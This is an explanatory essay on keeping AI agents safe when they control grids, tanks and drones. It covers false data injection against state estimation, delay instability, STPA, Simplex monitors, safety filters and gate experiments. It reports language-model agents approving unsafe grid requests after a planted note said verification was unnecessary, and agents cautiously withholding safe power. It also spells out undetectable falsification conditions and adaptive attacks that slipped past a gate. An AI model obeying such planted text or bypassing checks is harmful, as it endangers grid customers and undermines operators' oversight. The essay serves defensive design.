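Agents can agree on a number, follow their instructions and still damage the equipment they run. They may all rely on the same false or outdated measurements. Several agents may also correct the same problem at once, each by an amount that would have been right if it had acted alone. Simple algebra and calculus give the exact conditions under which each case becomes dangerous, provided the process behaves roughly as the equations assume.

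### How a control room checks its meters

A grid's control room collects readings from many imperfect meters and computes the state of the grid that fits them best. Engineers call this state estimation. The simplest version is linear:

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n unknown quantities (in a transmission grid, usually the voltage angle at each node), z lists the m meter readings and e lists the meter errors. H is a table that gives the reading each meter would show for any given state, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. With more meters than unknowns, software can check the readings against each other. It first finds the best-fitting state x̂ by weighted least squares,

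x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives accurate meters more weight. It then works out what the meters should have shown, Hx̂, and measures the gap. The size of this gap, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the residual. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the software concludes that at least one reading is bad.

Suppose three sensors measure the load on the transformer in the earlier example, each with a typical error of 1 kW. The estimate is then the average of their readings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.0 gives a false alarm in 1% of checks.

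| Sensors shifted by 5 kW | Readings (kW) | Estimate | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461, 459, 460 | 460 | 1.4 | No |
| Third | 461, 459, 465 | 461.7 | 4.3 | Yes |
| First and second | 466, 464, 460 | 463.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| All three | 466, 464, 465 | 465 | 1.4 | No |

A shift in one sensor triggers the alarm, but the same shift in all three leaves the residual exactly as it was.

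The third row shows a different problem. A standard response to an alarm is to discard the reading furthest from its estimate and repeat the test. This works when only the third sensor is wrong. But when the first two are wrong, the third reading is still the furthest from its estimate, so the software discards the only correct value and settles on 465.

The threshold is also a compromise. With a check every ten seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 86 false alarms a day. Raising τ to 4.8 would reduce that to about one every 12 days, but then all four rows of the table would pass the check.

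### False data that fits the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the last row is an instance of a general rule. Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of errors c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new gap is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

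which is the same as before. The false readings look exactly like true readings from a grid in a different state. The attacker can choose any c, so the error can be as large as the attacker likes.

Subtracting 70 kW from all three sensors' readings would make the 460 kW overload look like a safe 390 kW. Comparing the agents' conclusions would not reveal the error, because all the agents use the same readings.

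The attacker does not always have to change every meter. Suppose the transformer feeds two streets, with a meter on each street and a third measuring the total. To add a false 30 kW to the first street, the attacker raises the readings of that street's meter and the total meter by 30 kW and leaves the other street's meter alone. Any two of the meters are enough for some undetectable attack. With the two street meters, for example, the attacker can raise one reading and lower the other by the same amount, so their sum still matches the total. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such an attack, whichever meters they are.

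In large grids, an attacker who chooses which meters to corrupt can need far fewer of them, because each unknown affects only the meters near it. In simulations of a 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker could set one chosen unknown to a chosen false value by corrupting only 10 meters in most cases. When the attacker didn't need a specific error, an ordinary PC found an attack on at most four meters in about 110 milliseconds.

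Such an attack is harder to carry out than to compute. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only in the control centre. The attacker also has to alter readings from meters that are often in guarded substations. The linear model is only an approximation, and it is less accurate in large grids. For the full nonlinear model, with readings h(s) for a state s, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the corresponding attack as a = h(ŝ + c) − h(ŝ), which requires the attacker to know the estimated state ŝ as well as the layout.

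Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something is wrong. That safeguard weakens if an orchestrator acts on the estimate before anyone looks at it.

The same algebra applies to genuine failures, which *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) treats as a special case of attacks. If a technician calibrates all three transformer sensors against the same faulty instrument, the sensors may all read 5 kW too high, and the residual test will not detect the error.

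### Checking how readings change over time

The residual test checks the readings at a single moment. A monitor that also uses the physics of the process can check whether the readings change plausibly over time.

Suppose an attacker subtracts 20 degrees from the readings of all the transformer's temperature sensors. The readings still agree with each other. But a transformer that really was 20 degrees cooler, at the same load, would warm towards the same final temperature. If its thermal time constant is two hours, the difference would shrink to about 7 degrees after two hours. A constant 20-degree offset therefore reveals the attack, as does the sudden drop at the start if the monitor was already running.

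Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out what such monitors can and cannot detect. They call an attack undetectable if the process could have produced the same measurements from some other starting condition with no attack at all. Their model of the process is

E dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du

where x is the state, y the measurements and u the attack signal. The matrices A, C and E describe the process and its sensors, while B and D mark the places that the attacker can reach. An undetectable attack exists if and only if some number s, some non-zero x and some g satisfy

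(sE − A)x − Bg = 0  and  Cx + Dg = 0

The first equation means that, under the attacker's input, the process would follow a disturbance of the form x that grows or fades as e^(st). The second means that the disturbance's effects on the measurements cancel out completely.

In the temperature example the attacker controls only the sensors, so B is zero and the false offset has to follow the natural behaviour of the process. If the process is stable, the offset must fade away. An attacker who can also act on the process has more freedom. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a theft of water from a reservoir in a model town network, with the attacker falsifying the measurements to hide the loss. A monitor that checks only one moment at a time is weaker still, because it cannot detect any attack that acts on the process alone, which leaves the readings true and consistent with each other.

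Identifying which sensors are bad is harder than detecting that some are. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a monitor can identify any k corrupted points only if no undetectable attack exists on 2k points or fewer. When three sensors measure the same quantity, an undetectable attack must corrupt all three. The monitor can therefore identify one bad sensor but not two, which explains the third row of the table.

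These theorems assume a linear process and an attacker who knows every parameter and the full state of the process at all times. Few real attackers know nearly that much, so the results establish what no monitor can guarantee but are little help in estimating how often an attack would succeed.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to protect some meters so well that nobody can alter them. If the protected meters alone are enough to determine the state, then any a = Hc that leaves them unchanged must have c = 0, and the attacker can do nothing undetected. This takes at least n protected meters, and not every set of n is enough. For the transformer's load, one sensor out of three is enough. The two streets need two out of three, and the 300-node grid needs about 300 of its 1,122. Protecting fewer still limits the attacker's choices. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation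 against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews ways to choose which meters to protect on a limited budget, and notes that one of these strategies does not account for the nonlinear model.

Physical watermarking tests whether the readings respond to the equipment. The battery controller adds a small random variation to its output, perhaps half a kilowatt up or down, in a pattern that only the monitor has. The transformer readings should contain the same pattern. In a replay attack, an intruder records normal readings and plays them back later. The monitor can detect this because the recording lacks the current pattern.

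The pattern causes a slight, permanent disturbance of the process. If readings vary by about 1 kW at random for other reasons, a monitor needs 100 of them before a half-kilowatt pattern stands out at five times the random error. Halving the pattern would disturb the battery less, but the monitor would then need 400 readings.

Watermarking does not detect an attacker who subtracts 70 kW from the live readings, because the readings still contain the response to the secret test signal. In a linear process, that response and the effect of the attack add together. Pasqualetti and colleagues used this to prove that an attack undetectable without a secret signal stays undetectable with one.

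An independent model compares the sensor readings with data from another source, such as the sum of the household meters or a load forecast based on the weather. It can expose a false 390 kW that the residual test accepts, but only if the model's error is smaller than the falsification. A forecast that is often wrong by 80 kW would not help here. The operator also has to pay for the second data source and make sure an intruder cannot reach both.

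In *Resilient and Adaptive Autonomy Using Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Schaff (2026) reports learned models that forecast when a system is about to become unstable, tested on data ranging from a small electronic system to a simulated power grid. He acknowledges that models trained in advance perform poorly during a targeted attack, and his solution is to keep updating the model during operation. However, an attacker who changes the readings slowly might exploit these updates to make the model classify the false readings as normal.

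### Acting on old information

True measurements can also mislead an agent if it takes too long to act on them. Let x be the deviation of the load from its target, and suppose a controller continuously corrects it at a rate proportional to the deviation it measured T seconds earlier:

dx/dt = −k x(t − T)

The number k is the strength of the correction. With k = 0.05 per second, for example, the controller responds to a deviation of 60 kW by changing the load at a rate of 3 kW per second.

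Without delay, any positive k brings the deviation to zero, and a larger k does so faster. With delay, the controller keeps correcting for T seconds after the deviation reaches zero, which creates a new deviation in the opposite direction. If k is large enough, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

To find the limit, look for a swing that neither grows nor fades. Substituting x = e^(iωt) into the equation gives iω = −k e^(−iωT), which splits into two conditions:

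k cos(ωT) = 0  and  ω = k sin(ωT)

The first condition is met for the lowest frequency when ωT = π/2, and the second then gives ω = k. So the swing sustains itself when kT = π/2, or about 1.57, and has a period of 4T. The deviation dies out only if

kT < π/2

If an agent needs 16 seconds to read the measurements, decide and issue a command, k has to stay below π/32, or about 0.098 per second. Close to that limit, the load would swing up and down for a long time, with a period of about 64 seconds. To avoid overshooting, kT must be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, which means k ≤ 0.023 per second. About 7% of a sudden deviation would then remain after 80 seconds. This is fast enough for the transformer but far too slow for a falling grid frequency.

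With a delay of a tenth of a second, the interval in Bernstein and colleagues' scheme, k can be as high as 15.7 per second. This is the reason to have slow agents choose targets and a local controller make the fast corrections.

An agent that sets targets is still subject to the limit. An orchestrator that keeps revising the battery's target based on the latest transformer reading creates its own feedback loop, and that loop's k and T must satisfy the same inequality.

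The designer also has to allow for the longest delay, because an agent's decision time varies. A correction strength of 0.06 per second is stable with a 16-second delay, where kT is 0.96, but not with a 30-second delay, where kT is 1.8. A busy server or an extra tool call could lengthen the delay that much without any change to the agent's instructions.

### Two correct agents, one unstable system

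Now suppose two agents watch the same transformer. One adjusts the battery and the other the car chargers. Each has a delay of 16 seconds and a k of 0.0625 per second, so kT = 1. Either agent works when an engineer tests it alone. After a sudden excess of 60 kW, the load swings to 30 kW below the target, then to 14 kW above it, and settles.

With both agents running, their corrections add:

dx/dt = −k x(t − T) − k x(t − T) = −2k x(t − T)

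The combined value is 2, which is above 1.57. The same 60 kW excess now leads to a swing of 90 kW below the target, then 125 kW above it, and the swings keep growing. In practice they would stop growing once the battery and the chargers reached their maximum rates, but by then a relay might have disconnected the transformer.

Neither agent is faulty, and there is no intruder. Testing each agent more thoroughly on its own would not reveal the problem, because it arises only from their combined effect.

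The conflict is simpler when language-model agents act in separate steps, as they may, each waiting for the result of its last command. Suppose two agents each measure a load 60 kW above the target, and each removes 60 kW. Either command alone would correct the load in one step, but together they remove 120 kW and leave it 60 kW below the target. Both agents then add 60 kW back, which returns the load to 60 kW above the target. With three such agents, the error doubles at every step.

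The simplest remedy is to put one agent in charge of each quantity. Alternatively, the orchestrator can divide the correction, so that each of the two agents uses half the original k. The combined kT is then 1, and if one agent stops, the other still corrects the load, only more slowly. But such a division has to change whenever the team does. Three agents with kT = 0.4 each add up to 1.2, which is stable. A fourth agent with the same setting brings the sum to 1.6, which is not, although nobody has touched the original three. (Simple addition works here because all the agents have the same delay. With different delays, the designer has to analyse the combined equation.)

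Li and Zhu describe teams of security agents as many interlocking loops of sensing, reasoning and acting, which run at the same time and on different time scales. In a physical system, any two loops that act on the same quantity affect each other's stability, even if the agents exchange no messages, so someone also has to notice where the loops overlap.

### Searching for unsafe combinations

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the accident model STAMP to explain accidents like the two-controller example. Older methods such as fault trees start from a component that breaks. Leveson argues, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin instead with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP.

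Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, sets out its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the transformer, a loss might be a blackout of 200 homes, and the hazard a load above 400 kW for longer than the transformer can bear.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and which feedback each controller receives. People belong in it too, such as the operator who approves the switching.
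3. Go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

The third step uses a fixed list of questions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) asks whether a hazard could arise if a command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. Applied to the command "discharge the battery to relieve the transformer", the questions lead back to the problems above:

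| How the command is unsafe | How it could happen with every agent working correctly |
|---|---|
| Absent | False readings of 390 kW hide the overload |
| Incorrect | The charger agent has already corrected the load, so the two corrections overshoot |
| Mistimed | The command responds to a reading that is 16 seconds old |
| Cut short | The discharge ends after an hour, as forecast, but the peak continues |

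Each entry leads to a safety constraint, such as "only one agent at a time may correct the transformer's load". The engineers then change the design and repeat the analysis.

STPA can lead an engineer to ask what happens if both agents act at once, but the engineer needs the delay equation to find that 2 is too much and 1 is not. STPA also gives no probabilities.

The work of an STPA analysis grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The 20 control actions also form 190 pairs, any of which might conflict. The framework uses language models for the repetitive parts of the analysis, which saves labour but adds another agent that someone has to check for mistakes.

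### STPA applied to AI agents

Several works from 2025 and 2026 apply STPA or its underlying model to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly, depending on the environment and the state of the system. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares the weaknesses of language-model agents with known human errors. It argues for designing the系统 surrounding agents to contain their mistakes, as industries that depend on fallible people do, and relying less on making each agent safe by itself.

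In slides on STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) similarly criticizes attack exercises on generative AI for focusing on the model instead of the whole system and for lacking a connection to real-world harm. Getting a battery agent to produce a wrong number shows little about danger until someone traces what the PLC and the relay would do with it.

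*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for a deployed AI model. One requires the safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. Under this rule, an operator who replaces an orchestrator's language model with a more capable one would have to repeat the safety analysis, even if every interface stays the same.

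*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to perform STPA. The tool produces a safety report rather than a physical command, and its controllers are the language model, a layer of validators, a program that collects votes, a gate that releases the report and an engineer on call. The hazards found include an unlogged model call, a report sent out with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A grid orchestrator with a similar chain of checks could have equivalent problems, such as sending a switching plan before the power-flow check has finished.

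*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, is the closest match to agents in physical systems. It applies STPA-Coordination, an extension of STPA for several controllers that have to work together, to missions with multiple drones. Observations from the programme showed degraded communication, unclear roles, and differences between what the human operators intended and what the autonomous agents were doing. Unclear roles can create the two-controller problem if two drones respond to the same gap in a formation, and poor communication lengthens the delay before either corrects the mistake.

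## Theory and tests of limits on what agents can command

A constraint such as "only one agent at a time may correct the transformer's load" works only if some part of the system enforces it while the agents run. That part can be much simpler than the agents. The computer scientist Lui Sha explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using the example of sorting a list. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that someone has proved correct. The fast program runs in a sealed compartment, where it can rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A short check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

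Commands to physical equipment are hard to check because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the process could still be recovered after the command. This check blocks dangerous commands but allows wasteful ones, so an agent can do useful work under it without being trusted.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's design is called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works as follows:

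1. An advanced controller proposes commands. This can be a learned controller or a language-model agent, and nobody has to verify it.
2. A simple, verified controller stands by. Engineers have proved that it can keep the process within its limits from any state in a "recoverable region".
3. A monitor reads the state of the process and decides which controller is in charge.
4. The switching rule hands control to the simple controller before the process can leave the recoverable region.
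5. The return rule sets out when the advanced controller gets control back.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

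Sha still requires proof that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, that the verified parts run on time, and that the simple controller works correctly despite every kind of fault the design is meant to withstand. Under the first requirement, for example, a language-model agent must not have write access to the monitor's settings.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can change the advanced controller without repeating the verification. This helps an operator who replaces a language model every few months, but engineers still need to repeat the hazard analysis, because the monitor enforces only the limits they gave it.

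Simplex also depends less on diversity than voting does. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which summarise Sha's 2001 paper on the architecture, attribute reliability mainly to a simple, dependable core component. If nine language models share a mistake, a vote among them will select the wrong answer, but a monitor's check does not depend on how many models agree.

### When the monitor has to switch

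Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 100 cm. The level rises by at most 2 cm per second, the valve takes 5 seconds to close, and the monitor checks the level every second. The simple controller only closes the valve.

The switching level follows by working backwards from the overflow. The level can rise by 10 cm while the valve closes, so the simple controller can only guarantee to prevent an overflow if it starts at 90 cm or below. The level can rise another 2 cm between checks. The monitor must therefore switch at

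100 − 2 × (5 + 1) = 88 cm

A tank level of 87.9 cm passes one check, reaches at most 89.9 cm by the next and stops at or below 99.9 cm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general method of shrinking the recoverable region by the most the system's state can change in one time step.

At 95 cm with the valve fully open, the tank has not overflowed, but closing the valve may no longer prevent an overflow. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not crashed yet but is not safe.

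Poor monitoring reduces the usable part of the tank. If the sensor can read 3 cm too low, the monitor has to switch at 85 cm. If the monitor checks only every ten seconds, perhaps because a language model does the checking, it has to switch at 70 cm.

The system also needs a rule for when the agent gets control back. If this happened as soon as the level fell below 88 cm, the agent could demand full flow again, and the valve would keep opening and closing. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out equipment. A "latched" design leaves the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met. If that condition is that the level has fallen to 60 cm, at least 14 seconds pass before the next switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead uses a waiting time to let the process settle before control returns.

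### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex closes the valve even when a slightly lower flow would be enough. A safety filter adjusts the command instead. It often relies on a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command u only if

∇h(x) · f(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0

Here γ is a positive constant and f(x, u) is the rate at which the state x changes under the command u, so the first term is the rate of change of h. The condition limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as h does, so a process that starts in the safe set stays there. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the agent's by minimising ‖u − u_agent‖².

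Suppose a pump that responds instantly replaces the slow valve, and u is the rate at which the level rises, in cm per second. With h = 100 − level, the condition becomes u ≤ γ(100 − level). If γ is 0.1 per second, the limit at 60 cm is 4 cm per second, which is more than the pump can deliver, so the agent is unrestricted. At 90 cm the limit is 1 cm per second, which reduces a request for 1.6 to 1 but leaves a request for 0.7 unchanged.

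This function would not work with the slow valve, because water keeps flowing in for seconds after the filter reduces the commanded flow. The designer would have to include the valve's position in x and find a different h. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

Sources disagree about whether switching or filtering is more prone to chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and recommend filters as a remedy, though filters require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the drawbacks of filters and describes Simplex as better suited to real-time systems with little computing power.

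According to *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a filter works only if the action, the state and the constraints are in a form that it can evaluate. A language-model agent can produce an instruction that isn't, such as "Ease off the pump if it sounds rough", which has no nearest safe value. The agent has to name a device and give a number before the filter can evaluate the command.

### Shielding a learned controller

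When a filter or switch of this kind protects a learned controller, researchers often call it a shield. Some learned controllers choose from a list of actions, so the designer must define which permitted action is "closest". *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) does this for computer networks by assigning a penalty to each substitution. For example, if the agent is not allowed to quarantine a suspicious device, limiting the device's traffic is a closer substitute than allowing all of it.

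A shield can also operate during training, so that the controller learns to work with it. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) trained drone controllers this way in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. They left the shield off for the first half of training, because early restrictions would have hindered exploration, and then gradually increased the required distance between drones.

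They then flew three small drones through two shared waypoints, with the filter active in both flights. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with a controller trained with the filter, and in 25.29 seconds with one trained without it. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint, and it had to go round again. The extra 12 seconds therefore came from adding the filter to a controller that had not trained with it.

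### Limits that do not add up

Now suppose the tank has two inlets, each with its own agent, valve and monitor. Each inlet can raise the level by 2 cm per second, and each monitor switches at 88 cm, which is correct for one inlet. Together the inlets can raise it by 4 cm per second. From just under 88 cm, the level can rise 4 cm before the next check and another 20 cm while the valves close, reaching almost 112 cm. Both monitors work as their designers proved they would, but the correct switching level for two inlets is 76 cm.

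Vehicles have a geometric version of this problem. Among three aircraft, every pair may have room to avoid each other, but a turn away from one aircraft can lead towards another. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that began inside every pairwise safe set. All three tried to avoid a collision, but they still came closer than the required distance. Researchers call such a starting position a "leaky corner". Computing the safe set for the whole group would exclude these positions, but the computation quickly becomes impractical as the group grows.

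A shared budget is the simplest remedy for the tank. If the two inlets may add 2 cm per second in total, and each gets half, 88 cm is correct again. But neither inlet can use the other's share when the other is idle. Agents could borrow unused shares from a common account, but the account must handle one request at a time, or both agents could take the same spare capacity.

Assume-guarantee contracts extend this idea to other kinds of limit. Each component guarantees something, assuming that the others meet their own guarantees. The first inlet's contract might guarantee that its inflow will stay below 1 cm per second and the tank will not overflow, assuming that all other inflow stays below 1 cm per second. The second inlet has the same contract. Engineers can check each component separately, then check that every assumption follows from the other components' guarantees. *A Component-Based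 Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses monitors to enforce such contracts during operation, so that several unverified controllers can run without breaking the joint limits. If someone installs a third inlet, though, the assumption about all other inflow no longer holds, and engineers must revise the contracts.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes contracts between layers for language-model agents. For example, one layer guarantees a speed limit, and the layer below relies on that limit to guarantee that no collision occurs. The paper treats changing the limits during operation as an open problem. An orchestrator faces this problem when it reassigns a budget between two inlets. It should lower one inlet's share, wait for the slow valve to close that far, and only then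 raise the other's.

### When no command is permitted

Two filters can also conflict. Suppose a pump moves water from an upper tank to a lower one. To prevent overflow, the upper tank's filter requires a flow of at least 1.5 litres per second, while the lower tank's filter allows at most 1. No pump speed satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution.

The designer has to decide in advance what the system does when it cannot satisfy every limit at once. It could use another device, such as a valve that stops the flow into the upper tank. It could also rank the limits and break the less important one, which is reasonable if one tank would spill water and the other acid. Keeping the process out of such states is better still.

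Choi and colleagues combine ranking with avoidance. Each vehicle's filter deals only with the neighbour posing the most urgent risk, and training penalises vehicles for approaching each other when several are close together. When vehicles must stay 2,200 feet apart, "close" means within about 4,600 feet. They prove that a vehicle can avoid all the others if at most one is that close to it. They do not prove that the others can avoid each other, so the formal guarantee still covers only pairs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also lists combining barriers across many agents as an open problem, especially when communication is intermittent.

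### Tests with drones and air taxis

In simulations with four drones, Choi and colleagues' method and two alternatives all did well. But with eight drones, a drone came too close to another in 9.1% of recorded moments under a controller that had learned its own safety rule, and in 8.8% under a standard barrier function. This happened in none of the recorded moments under Choi and colleagues' method, and every drone reached its goal.

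They also simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area, comparing three ways of training the controller:

| Traffic | Training | Mean travel time | Moments too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 aircraft merging | No filter | 676 s | 0.055% |
| | Filter | 618 s | 0.042% |
| | Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | No filter | 987 s | 0.058% |
| | Filter | 781 s | 0.129% |
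| | Filter and crowding penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both cases, so safety measures do not always slow a fleet down. Its safety benefit was less consistent. In the crossing traffic, it was barely safer than training without a filter, and training with the filter alone more than doubled the share of time that aircraft were too close together. The aircraft moved in only two dimensions, so they could not climb to avoid a conflict.

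### Tests on simulated grids

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests a gate that runs a power-flow calculation on each proposed command and releases the command only if the result stays within fixed limits. The limits include shared caps on how much load the operator may disconnect in total and at critical sites. On a 14-node test grid, 421 of 500 commands proposed under attack were unsafe. A check of the command format released all 421, a filter for suspicious text released 210, and the gate released none. The gate usually took less than half a millisecond.

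The result is weaker than it looks because a random generator rather than a language model produced the proposals, and the gate used the same grid model that defined which commands were unsafe. Rafy acknowledges this and also tested the gate with wrong data. The gate approved 30% of unsafe commands when the power lines could carry 20% less than it assumed. Each trial covered only one command, so the experiment did not test whether several agents could together use up a shared limit.

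*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker falsifies the measurements that both the agent and the gate use. The simulated grid had 123 nodes and 26 solar installations, and the agents asked to release solar power that the operator was holding back. A request was unsafe if it would push any voltage above 105% of its nominal value. Xia chose requests close to that limit.

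| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Power-flow check and bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

The last gate reads up to four customer meters that the attacker does not control, at the points where the request would raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading. If a meter shows 104.3% and the predicted rise is 1 point, the gate rejects the request, even if the falsified estimate is only 103.6%. If the request passes, the gate applies a quarter or half of it and checks whether the voltage responds as predicted.

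The gate had to let the independent readings override the other data. It approved 8% of unsafe requests when it compared the four readings directly with the limit, but 32% when the readings were fed into the ordinary state estimate. Both methods were tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests.

An attacker who knew the design also got past the gate by making the solar installations appear to be almost at full output already. This made the predicted rise look small, and the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia blocked this method by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands, but attacks adapted to the new version still succeeded 20% of the time.

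Xia also gave three of Anthropic's Claude models access to the meters. Without a gate, none of them caused a violation in 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, because they usually chose to check the meters. When Xia added a note claiming that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests, all of which the gate would have blocked.

The agents' own caution held back more power than the gate did. They released only 68–76% of the power that was safe to release, compared with 96% for a simple program that used the estimate as given and was backed by the gate. Adding the gate to the agents reduced the share they released by at most another 4 percentage points.

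In a further test, two of the models could choose whether to call the gate as a tool. They called it in at least 93% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from errors in the gate, mostly where the grid's records assigned equipment to the wrong phase. Enforcing the check still protects against agents that would otherwise skip it, but the check's accuracy is limited by its data. The study covered one grid and one family of models, so other agents may be less careful.

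### Unknown safe sets and systems that cannot stop

The safe set of a large grid is much harder to write down than the tank's, which takes one line of arithmetic. One alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state during operation and check that it leads to a small set of states already known to be safe. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace an advance proof that the fallback controller is safe. In the paper's simulations, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the architecture prevented collisions.

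Another option is to learn the safe set from examples of failure, which gives weaker guarantees. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a learned filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, but also from lifting the bag at all. Hand-written rules also have gaps. In *PowerLens* (2026), which uses language models to manage phone settings, rules cut violations from 17.0% to 0.59%, and the remaining violations came from combinations that no rule covered.

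People can end up switching off a protection system that intervenes too often. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, pulling the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore made it wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

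A grid also has no obvious safe state, because switching it off is the failure the operator wants to avoid. Most aircraft have a similar problem because they cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fallback in which the aircraft circles in a safe area. For the overloaded transformer, the equivalent could be a fixed rule that discharges the battery and slows the car chargers. The battery eventually runs down, so the recoverable region depends on its charge as well as the load.

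When Rafy's gate rejects an unsafe command, it takes no action except to alert a person or another controller. That is sensible when an agent asks to release more solar power, but it does not relieve a transformer that is already overloaded. A gate for the transformer would need a tested action to take in place of the rejected one.

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) identifies a practical use for filters on power grids, because operators cannot verify the controllers of thousands of small devices one by one, and manufacturers may not want to disclose how the controllers work. But it reports little research on how the filters would fit into existing power systems and markets.

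### A deterministic orchestration layer

Some in industry want to build these limits into the orchestrator. In Control Global's *Avoid irrecoverable failure with industrial orchestration* (2026), Caleb Eastman of Siemens, which sells industrial control systems, proposes a layer between AI models and plant controllers. The layer would be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. It would override AI recommendations that break fixed rules, keep a live picture of the whole plant and log every decision.

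Eastman's article gives no test data for any of its claims for this design. One claim is that fixed rules keep operations within safe bounds however capable the AI becomes. Simplex theory and the grid tests support this only where the rules cover the hazard and the layer's data are correct; a deterministic layer with outdated line ratings, for example, will make the same mistake every time.

He also claims that a shared picture of the plant prevents cascading failures. Such a picture would help coordinate agents and manage joint budgets, but Xia's results are a reason not to use it to check commands. His third claim is that replaying the log helps engineers recover faster. This is plausible, and Rafy's gate keeps a log that reveals tampering, but neither source measured recovery times.

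The layer should leave some limits for PLCs to enforce. An orchestrator that checks the tank every ten seconds would have to stop the inflow at 70 cm, whereas a PLC beside the valve can wait until 88 cm. The orchestrator is better placed to divide the inflow between the two inlets, because it receives both agents' requests. If the orchestrator then fails, each PLC can keep enforcing the last share it confirmed, and the tank still will not overflow.

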